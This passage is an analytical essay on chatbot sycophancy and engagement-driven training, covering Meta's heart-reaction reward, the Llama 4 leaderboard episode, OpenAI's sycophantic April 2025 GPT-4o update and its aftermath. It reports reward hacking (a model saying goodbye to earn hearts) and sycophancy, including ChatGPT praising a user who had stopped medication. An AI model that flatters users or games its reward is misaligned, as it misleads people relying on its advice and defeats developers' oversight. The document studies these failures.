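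The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted it and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the most weight on love sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when it couldn't identify what the user wanted.

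The love reward had less than a quarter of the total weight even in that version. It may still have had so much influence partly because each reward applied to its own set of requests. The helpfulness reward did not score the replies that the love reward scored, so a cheerful but useless reply was not directly penalized. Han and colleagues suggest fixing this in future work by giving credit for predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

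Otherwise, replies changed mainly in tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The love reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. It would have scored the candle-maker's chatbot little higher for being right about her subscriber figure. Any pressure towards accuracy therefore had to come from the other rewards. These results aren't direct evidence of sycophancy, because a cheerful chatbot can still disagree.

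The experiment also shows that training on different user signals can change a chatbot's behavior in opposite ways. The versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to bring conversations to a close, while Chai's reward for continued conversation had the opposite effect. A company that trained on hearts and judged the result by minutes of use might conclude that the training had failed. Han and colleagues do not report whether the extra hearts brought more people back, although retention was their reason for choosing hearts.

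### Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 episode

Companies can also tune a model to please people who are not their customers. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the voting site Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than one against a weak opponent. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

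Meta publicised a high LMArena score when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its head of generative AI announced that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417. People could download only a different version. On 8 April, LMArena said that the version it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced both statements. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to tighten its rules.

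In those contests, the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2025). Meta said only that this version was optimised for chat and was one of several it was testing. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental".

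By the time Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the episode in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the released version of Maverick ranked 35th. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. The difference in rank therefore roughly indicates how much a company can gain by tuning for voters' tastes, though Meta has not said exactly what it changed.

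Meta had also privately tested 27 versions in the month before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will overstate the model's quality because it partly reflects luck. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The site disputed the size of this effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated that choosing among 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead would mean winning about 51.6% of contests instead of half. The site also said that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

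This reply addresses only scores that are too high by chance. New votes would correct those, but they wouldn't lower a score that is high because voters like emojis and enthusiasm. Singh and colleagues also raise the problem of models fitted to voters' tastes, because companies receive data from their models' contests and can train on it. In their experiment, raising the share of such data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

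### Correcting votes for style

The site had begun to adjust for style before Llama 4 appeared. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran it, introduced a correction for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. The method adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A − style of B).

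Arena estimates the models' strengths together with γ, the effect of style on votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with B, which is a log-odds of 0.405. If A's longer, better-formatted answers account for 0.3 of that, the remaining difference in strength is 0.105, and A would win about 53% of contests if both models wrote in the same style. Arena reports that with this correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

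A later version of the correction also accounted for emojis and tone. An AI model classified the tone of each chatbot's answers from very negative to very positive. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The experimental Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking once the correction included tone, while Claude 3.7 rose.

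These corrections rest on observed votes, not on an experiment that varied tone alone. If better models also happen to be more cheerful, the method may attribute wins to tone that were due to substance. It can also miss sycophancy. It would lower the score of an enthusiastic, correct answer but not of a short, calm one that endorses the candle-maker's subscriber figure. Even so, by late October 2026 the correction applied to the site's default ranking, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

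Arena now also measures some kinds of dishonesty. Its *Product Changelog* announces an Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, for AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of completed work, but not flattery of the user.

### Companions and work assistants

The results from Chai and from Meta's characters are strong evidence that, in products built for conversation, developers can predict what keeps people engaged, train towards it and confirm the gains in randomised tests with real users. Both companies made engagement an explicit goal and published their methods, which partly answers the question about companies' intentions. They did not report measuring sycophancy, so the evidence does not show that they accepted it in exchange for engagement.

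Engagement is also a more reasonable goal for a companion or a fictional character than elsewhere. Someone who talks to a made-up pirate for an hour has probably enjoyed it, and there are no correct answers for the pirate to give. Even flattery can be part of the design. If the candle-maker creates a character described as her biggest fan, a model that follows instructions well will praise her plan, which becomes harmful if she treats the praise as advice.

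When people use a chatbot for work, a good answer often ends the conversation, so a better assistant could score lower on Meta's measure of depth. Developers can also test code and calculations automatically and reward correct results, as Nie and colleagues note when they contrast their own task with building a useful assistant. Developers can't test a chat about a friendship this way.

Meta AI offers some evidence about general assistants because people use it for both social conversation and practical tasks. Training on heart reactions had its largest effects in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which suggests that such training gains less from practical requests. But it still changed the whole model, and the lower helpfulness scores suggest that practical answers may have become worse.

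Zuckerberg told Patel that optimising too much for rankings like the Arena's had "led us astray" and had not produced the most usage or the best feedback within Meta AI. Meta had a reason to play down a ranking in which its released model had done badly, but the claim agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, also from Meta, that win rates are a poor guide to engagement. Zuckerberg described relying instead on what users report, what they say they want and their revealed preferences. That would keep Meta from pleasing Arena voters at the expense of its own users, but the company would be just as likely to reward flattery if those users like it.

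The important differences may therefore be between conversations more than between products. One person may ask the same assistant to fix a spreadsheet and to take her side in a quarrel. If the company trains a single model on her reactions to both answers, her reaction to the one about the quarrel can affect how the model answers her about spreadsheets.

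## How OpenAI came to release a sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of a company weighing users' approval against its own staff's doubts is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o of 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Within a weekend, users found that the new version praised almost anything. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be "closer to that than you realize", according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

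Three accounts explain how this happened. OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May 2025 is a first-hand account, but the company wrote it within days and had a reputation to protect. The New York Times published an investigation in November 2025. Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025). The Wall Street Journal followed in December with an account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on its users' choices. Neither newspaper is disinterested. The Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and the Journal's owner, News Corp, licenses its content to OpenAI.

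### Return rates and side-by-side choices

OpenAI began as a research laboratory and at first paid little attention to how often people used its products. The Times reports that this changed in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, when OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that the move was controversial because some researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used a model. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure for judging new versions.

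ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two slightly different answers and asks which is better. According to the Journal, users made such choices millions of times a day, and OpenAI also trained updates to GPT-4o on them, a method known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". The method resembles ordinary preference training, except that customers replace paid raters. Customers pick the answer that appeals to them, without the written instructions a company can give paid raters to mark down flattery.

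The Journal reports that some staff warned about this method. One reason for concern is that the same person asks the question and chooses between the answers. After the April update, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped develop RLHF there, said publicly that sycophancy "probably results" when one person does both (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). Shapira and colleagues later made the same conjecture, which remains untested.

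GPT-4o was nevertheless a commercial success. People involved in its training told the Journal that colleagues credited it with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025, and The Decoder describes it as an internal growth engine. It is hard to know how much of this growth came from training on users' choices, because over the same period OpenAI also gave free users a better model, improved ChatGPT's voice mode and launched an image generator that went viral in March 2025. But staff who believed this training had brought in users had a reason to continue it.

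### The candidate called HH

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training. According to the Times, they picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some ChatGPT users. A version that staff called HH won because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

That result is weak evidence that users prefer sycophancy, because HH also improved ChatGPT's memory and gave it fresher information, and an A/B test of the whole package cannot separate the effects of these changes. In the *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* experiment, people responded more to a better underlying model than to how much it flattered them, so HH may have won because of its other improvements. The result does show that a sycophantic model can win the kind of test on which companies base their releases.

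OpenAI also has staff try each new model by hand, which it calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A member of the team told the Times that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account in its post-mortem. The company says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that testers did not explicitly flag it in this update. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but made a vaguer complaint to the people who approved the release. If the team did pass on its specific concern, the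 post-mortem understates what OpenAI knew.

The table shows what each stage of OpenAI's review covered and what it found, according to the post-mortem.

| Stage | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | No problem reported |
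| Expert testing | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

No stage of OpenAI's release process included a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and a chatbot's tendency to mirror its user, but this work was not yet part of the process. Only the safety evaluations could normally block a release, and OpenAI had designed them mainly to detect deliberate misuse. They were poorly suited to detecting harmful answers to users who sincerely asked for advice.

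OpenAI could have tested HH for sycophancy. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions, one of them from Anthropic. These might not have caught the problem, since questions that check whether a model adopts a user's opinions can miss a model that overpraises a business plan. But testers could have given HH weak business plans and compared its answers with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Model Spec already said that ChatGPT should act as "a firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise".

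OpenAI says its final decision was whether to follow the positive evaluations and A/B results or the "subjective flags" of its expert testers. It released the model "due to the positive signals from the users", and a week later called this "the wrong call".

Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, is more sympathetic to the decision than many critics. He estimates that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good for HH. He also notes that new models often seem odd to someone, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong. Ignoring the testers' vague objections was therefore reasonable if they had objected to most updates and most had turned out well, but their doubts should have delayed the release if they rarely objected. OpenAI has not said how often the testers had objected before or how often they had been right.

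### Why HH flattered people

OpenAI tests changes to its training separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible even if nobody meant to reward flattery, since a modest change in how much each reward counts can reverse which of two answers scores higher.

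Lambert adds a likely technical reason why the ratings were risky. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, so anything specific to the request affects both equally. A thumbs up applies to a single answer and can reflect the topic or the user's mood, so a reward model trained on such ratings may learn to recognise happy users instead of good answers. Meta's training on hearts similarly taught a model to say goodbye. Lambert suspects that the reward was too easy to overoptimise, and that OpenAI had complicated its training faster than it had improved its tests.

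The Times, citing four employees, reports that an automated tool also contributed. OpenAI relied on it to analyse conversations and judge whether people liked them. The tool sometimes counted problematic behaviour, such as the chatbot expressing emotional closeness, as a sign of a happy user. OpenAI does not mention this tool in its post-mortem. If the employees are right, removing the thumbs ratings would have removed only part of the pressure towards flattery.

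Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design at OpenAI, said on X that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". The system message contains instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used users' feedback. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

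OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and hedged most of it. To establish how much the thumbs reward contributed, the company would need to train the same model with and without it and compare the results, as Meta did with hearts, but it has published no such comparison. The episode is a credible example of training on user signals making a model more sycophantic, but it does not show how large the effect is.

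### The return to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (quoted in Neowin, 2025). OpenAI later said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Users began complaining almost at once, and some started baiting ChatGPT into ridiculous answers. OpenAI monitored early use for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery, but this could only partly fix the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder (2025), said that once a company has trained sycophancy into a model's weights, it cannot simply switch it off with instructions. On Monday 28 April,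 OpenAI began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Free users had it back by Tuesday, and Altman said that paying users would follow later that day.

The previous model was a version from late March that staff called GG. In *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), OpenAI described it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with clearer answers and fewer emojis. Willison (2025) noted that it had just reached second place on the LM Arena leaderboard.

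GG was sycophantic too. On X that Sunday, Altman blamed "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, which included GG as well as HH, for making the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. The Journal also reports that ChatGPT remained sycophantic after the rollback, but OpenAI told users they were back to an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That was true compared with HH, but it could easily have led readers to think the problem was over.

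According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. That is understandable, since most people would notice if their assistant became worse at programming, but it meant keeping a model that OpenAI's chief executive had publicly described as too sycophantic.

Training on side-by-side choices may help explain why GG, the March version, also flattered people. OpenAI's post-mortem presents the reward based on thumbs ratings as new in the April update, so rolling back to GG would have removed it. But the company had already been training GPT-4o on users' choices between answers, and the rollback left the effects of that training in place. This explanation is an inference from the two accounts, and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

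### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI published two explanations of the episode. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared during the rollback, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison found that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer post-mortem that followed on 2 May. OpenAI made many promises across the two.

Most importantly, OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the release of HH if whoever had the final say had taken them seriously. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing,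 let some volunteers try new models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it would use training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, let users choose among several personalities, and look for more democratic ways to decide how ChatGPT behaves by default. A choice of personalities would help people who find the praise irritating, but it would do less for those who prefer uncritical agreement or do not recognise it.

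The company also promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". The effect depends heavily on how it measures this. Asking people a month later whether the advice they received was good could reduce the reward for flattery, but counting how many still use ChatGPT might not, because HH had already done well on daily return. OpenAI's diagnosis that it had relied on short-term feedback is incomplete if the return rates available to it also favored HH.

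In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law could not determine whether OpenAI had kept these promises. The company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. The brief also cites Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thinks solving the problem would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

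### A measurement failure or a commercial choice

Lambert argues that the release was an honest mistake and believes that OpenAI failed to measure the problem. Many respected people in AI had told him they thought the flattery was intentional and that OpenAI withdrew it only because of the reaction. But in his conversations with leading people who train models' behaviour at several AI companies, he found that increasing retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They were more worried about which sensitive topics a model should discuss.

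Several facts support him. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the people who approved HH had no measure of how sycophantic it was. Its own Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, although it had done well on the measures a company bent on engagement would care about most.

The Times and Journal reports give more support to a commercial explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the Times investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically to increase interaction. Return rates were an important measure, HH improved them, and the company released it over the objections of the team responsible for tone. Staff had also warned about training on users' choices. The people Lambert spoke to could be right about their own work, but their account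 may not apply to the product managers who compared return rates and helped choose between candidates. The quick withdrawal also fits a commercial explanation, since public ridicule harms the business.

Some versions of the commercial explanation go too far, such as ProPakistani's headline that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was "dangerously" sycophantic and kept it that way to keep users hooked. The same article reports that experts were alarmed because OpenAI had not fully tested for sycophancy. Without full testing, the company could suspect a problem, and could be negligent in failing to look, but it could not know how serious the problem was. The Times reports that Altman and other executives had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and that Altman asked colleagues to look into them. The emails should have made OpenAI more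 cautious about a model its testers found too validating, but this reporting does not show that anyone understood in April what they meant.

The two explanations are compatible. A company measures what it considers important, and by 2025 OpenAI had spent two years learning to measure whether people came back. It had put much less effort into measuring whether ChatGPT told them the truth about their plans. OpenAI's reviewers could detect HH's benefits but could not reliably detect its main fault, so HH could win without anyone preferring flattery to honesty. In that sense, the failure to measure sycophancy was partly a result of commercial priorities, even if OpenAI released HH in good faith.

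Internal records could show how much each explanation contributed. Georgetown Law asks who approved the update, what thresholds it had to meet and what earlier reports of sycophancy the company had received. It would also help to know how large HH's advantage in daily return was, and whether the people who approved HH discussed that advantage when they set aside the testers' doubts. A large advantage that dominated the discussion would point to a commercial choice. Lambert's account would look stronger if they hardly mentioned the advantage and talked mainly about better answers.

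The available evidence shows more clearly that OpenAI knowingly accepted sycophancy when it returned to GG than when it released HH. Before releasing HH, the company had good test results and a disputed warning. By the time it restored GG, Altman had said publicly that recent updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI still chose to accept some sycophancy, reportedly to get better mathematics, science and coding rather than more frequent visits. A company can therefore knowingly keep a flattering chatbot without wanting the flattery, if removing it would mean giving up something else it values.

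## OpenAI's choices after the rollback

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. The launch resembled a natural experiment, because hundreds of millions of people received a less flattering chatbot whether or not they wanted one, and OpenAI could observe their response. But the company changed much else about ChatGPT on the same day and has published very little of what it observed.

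### A less agreeable default

After the April episode, OpenAI developed tests for sycophancy and trained its model on requests that would normally lead it to agree too much. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and reports that OpenAI cut sycophantic replies by more than half on prompts designed to elicit them. OpenAI also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy sometimes reduces user satisfaction, so it knew when it released GPT-5 that people might like the model less for this reason.

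GPT-5 also replaced four models besides GPT-4o. A router now decided whether each request went to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI trains the router partly on user signals, such as which responses people prefer and when they switch models. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5.

Complaints followed within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding that felt... human". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, other users said the change had disrupted their routines, wanted unlimited use back, or announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody outside OpenAI knows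 how many did.

On 8 August, Altman told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, all paying users could pick it from a menu, as VentureBeat reported, but free users did not get it back. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model*.

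OpenAI was now knowingly offering GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic than the default model in the company's own tests. This is easier to defend than the April release, because subscribers had asked for GPT-4o and could switch away from it at any time. However, Altman said usage would determine how long OpenAI kept the model, and did not mention checking how its users were doing.

The Reddit posts came from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they cannot show what most users thought. Some people preferred the new manner. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, had people compare the two models' answers to personal questions. One evaluator, who had asked about dating, liked GPT-5's reply because it was less dramatic and more concise. In another case, GPT-5 gently advised someone whose many dates had led nowhere to work on self-awareness and ask trusted friends for feedback.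 These are also individual opinions, but they suggest that not everyone found GPT-5 cold because it praised them less.

OpenAI soon made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because people had found it too formal. A developer copied the company's notice into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum. In the notice, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported "no rise in sycophancy" in internal tests. The developer complained that "Great question!" now appeared in answers where it hadn't before. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how praising people's questions differs from sycophancy. OpenAI's claim could still be true, since a test of whether a model endorses false statements would not count stock compliments. But complimenting every question, regardless of its quality, is flattery in the ordinary sense.

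### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI had a reason to keep the new model's restraint. On 10 August, Altman wrote that the company did not want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in people in a fragile state. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, those percentages represent 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

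Because the conditions are rare, even small detection errors can distort these estimates. Suppose 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system caught them all but also wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else. The company would report 0.07%, more than twice the true figure. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the numbers considerably.

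The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's symptoms, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are unwell. OpenAI drew them from conversations after GPT-5's release and has published no matching figures for the months when GPT-4o was the default, so outsiders cannot check whether the figures fell as ChatGPT became less flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because constant validation could also affect people who are merely prone to delusional thinking. Studies suggest that this group may be 5–15% of the population.

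There is better evidence that GPT-5 handled such conversations more safely. Clinicians working with OpenAI found that an updated version, released on 3 October, gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI set the standards for a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. One of them told the Times that GPT-5's main weakness was missing harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

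Some of OpenAI's changes may also have reduced engagement. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, and the company added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

### Code Orange

OpenAI also wanted growth. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

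OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange that spring to put more resources into understanding and reducing sycophancy, according to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). Within about six months, executives used the same level of alarm again because the chatbot was not attractive enough to users.

The published reporting doesn't quite support reading Turley's message as an admission that OpenAI lost users because of safety. Reporters directly quoted only his remark about competition, and "safer" may be their own description of the model. Turley could have blamed its lower agreeableness, its dry tone, or something else. The 5% goal shows that OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT every day, but a company can pursue that with a faster app or better search results.

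That same month, OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec discouraging language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Meanwhile, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and was ready to bring back the friendlier manner people missed.

### Warmer defaults and a choice of personalities

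OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the company described the most-used version as "warmer by default and more conversational" and wrote that users had made clear they wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how warmth can turn into unfounded reassurance. A user had spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answered that most people probably didn't. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before it replies, said flatly that they didn't, and added that such moments make people more likeable and that anyone who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on. The second answer is kinder, and perhaps what the user needed, but the model had no information about what the people in the meeting thought. This is a single example that OpenAI picked to advertise the new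 tone, so it can't show how often this happens.

OpenAI objects that people often confuse warmth with sycophancy, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). In experiments by Isley and colleagues, considerate wording raised sycophancy scores without changing the verdict, which supports OpenAI's objection. Axios also warns that a chatbot that adapts its tone and memory to each person can create false intimacy or reinforce what that person already believes.

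Users could also change the tone themselves. GPT-5 had launched with four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI said all of them met its internal standard for sycophancy. GPT-5.1 expanded the menu to eight choices:

| Option | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|
| Default | Balanced |
| Professional | Polished and precise |
| Friendly (formerly Listener) | Warm and chatty |
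| Candid | Direct and encouraging |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative |
| Efficient (formerly Robot) | Concise and plain |
| Nerdy | Exploratory and enthusiastic |
| Cynical | None given |

OpenAI did not repeat its assurance about sycophancy for the new options. It also began testing separate controls for the warmth, conciseness and number of emojis in answers.

A personality setting has an advantage over a thumbs rating as evidence of what people want. Someone who picks a personality from a menu isn't reacting to a particular compliment or criticism, so the choice is closer to a considered preference. OpenAI weakened this advantage a little by letting ChatGPT offer to update the settings during a conversation.

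The larger limitation is that these settings mostly control style. The candle-maker could choose Candid and get fewer pleasantries, but she couldn't tell from the menu whether the chatbot would question her figure of 2,000 subscribers.

### The code red memo

At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red", which ranks above a code orange. Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models on the voting site LMArena. Altman told staff to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. The Associated Press summarised his memo as a call for better speed, reliability and personalisation. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, and described a code red as a way of focusing everyone on one goal.

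The memo also put "better use of user signals" at the centre of the plan to improve the model, and gave topping rankings like LMArena's as an example. The Journal took this as an instruction to rely more heavily on the kind of feedback that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, which is a reasonable reading, especially given the example. People who worked on GPT-4o told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected when the company entered one anonymously on LMArena. But "better use" could also mean filtering out ratings that reward flattery. Without the full memo, or a record of what engineers did next, outsiders cannot tell which Altman meant.

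Staff had seen that user signals could increase growth. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that the effect on daily active users was not just statistically significant, "but like a 'wow' bump". This is the most direct public evidence that training on users' choices benefited OpenAI commercially, but the speaker is anonymous and gave no number or time period. It is also unclear whether the bump appeared in a randomised comparison or only on the company's dashboards.

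Even if the increase came entirely from user signals, flattery may not have caused all of it. Training on millions of choices between answers also teaches a model what length, format and level of detail people like. Some of those lessons would make ChatGPT more useful, and a company could keep them while removing the rewards for agreement, if it could tell the two apart.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". The company also said it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence on future models. These are the right kinds of change, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight user signals had before or after, or how often expert reviewers have overruled those signals. Executives overruled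 some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, the model due that week, to have more time to improve it, though the Journal does not report that their concerns involved sycophancy.

### Whether less flattery cost OpenAI users

OpenAI made its model less agreeable, many people complained, and executives responded with a warmer tone and growth targets. These events are consistent with the idea that reducing sycophancy reduced use, but that link is an inference. OpenAI has published no data that isolate the effect, and the public accounts describe slower growth and lost market share without showing that the number of users fell.

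Several other causes are possible. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed models that people relied on and changed how ChatGPT chose between quick and slow answers. Reasoning models take longer, and the Journal reports that they are less suited to everyday jobs such as drafting an email. Google's new image generator went viral in August, and the Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store, so people who left ChatGPT in September may have wanted better image generation.

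Tone is the hardest cause to separate from sycophancy. The Reddit users who mourned GPT-4o wrote about warmth and understanding, which a chatbot can offer while disagreeing. GPT-5 was both less sycophantic and less warm, so either change could explain a drop in its appeal. To test this, OpenAI could randomly assign users to versions of one model that are equally fast and warm and differ only in how readily they endorse weak claims. It could then compare how many people in each group still used ChatGPT three months later. If OpenAI has run such a test, it has not released the results.

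Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the nearest public substitute, and its participants did not prefer a chatbot with extra flattery. But the researchers added flattery to a typical model, while OpenAI removed some from a model its users had grown attached to. People may object to losing flattery even if they would never have asked for it.

### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, and users got 15 days. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It also said this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the preferences of some subscribers influenced the default model for everyone.

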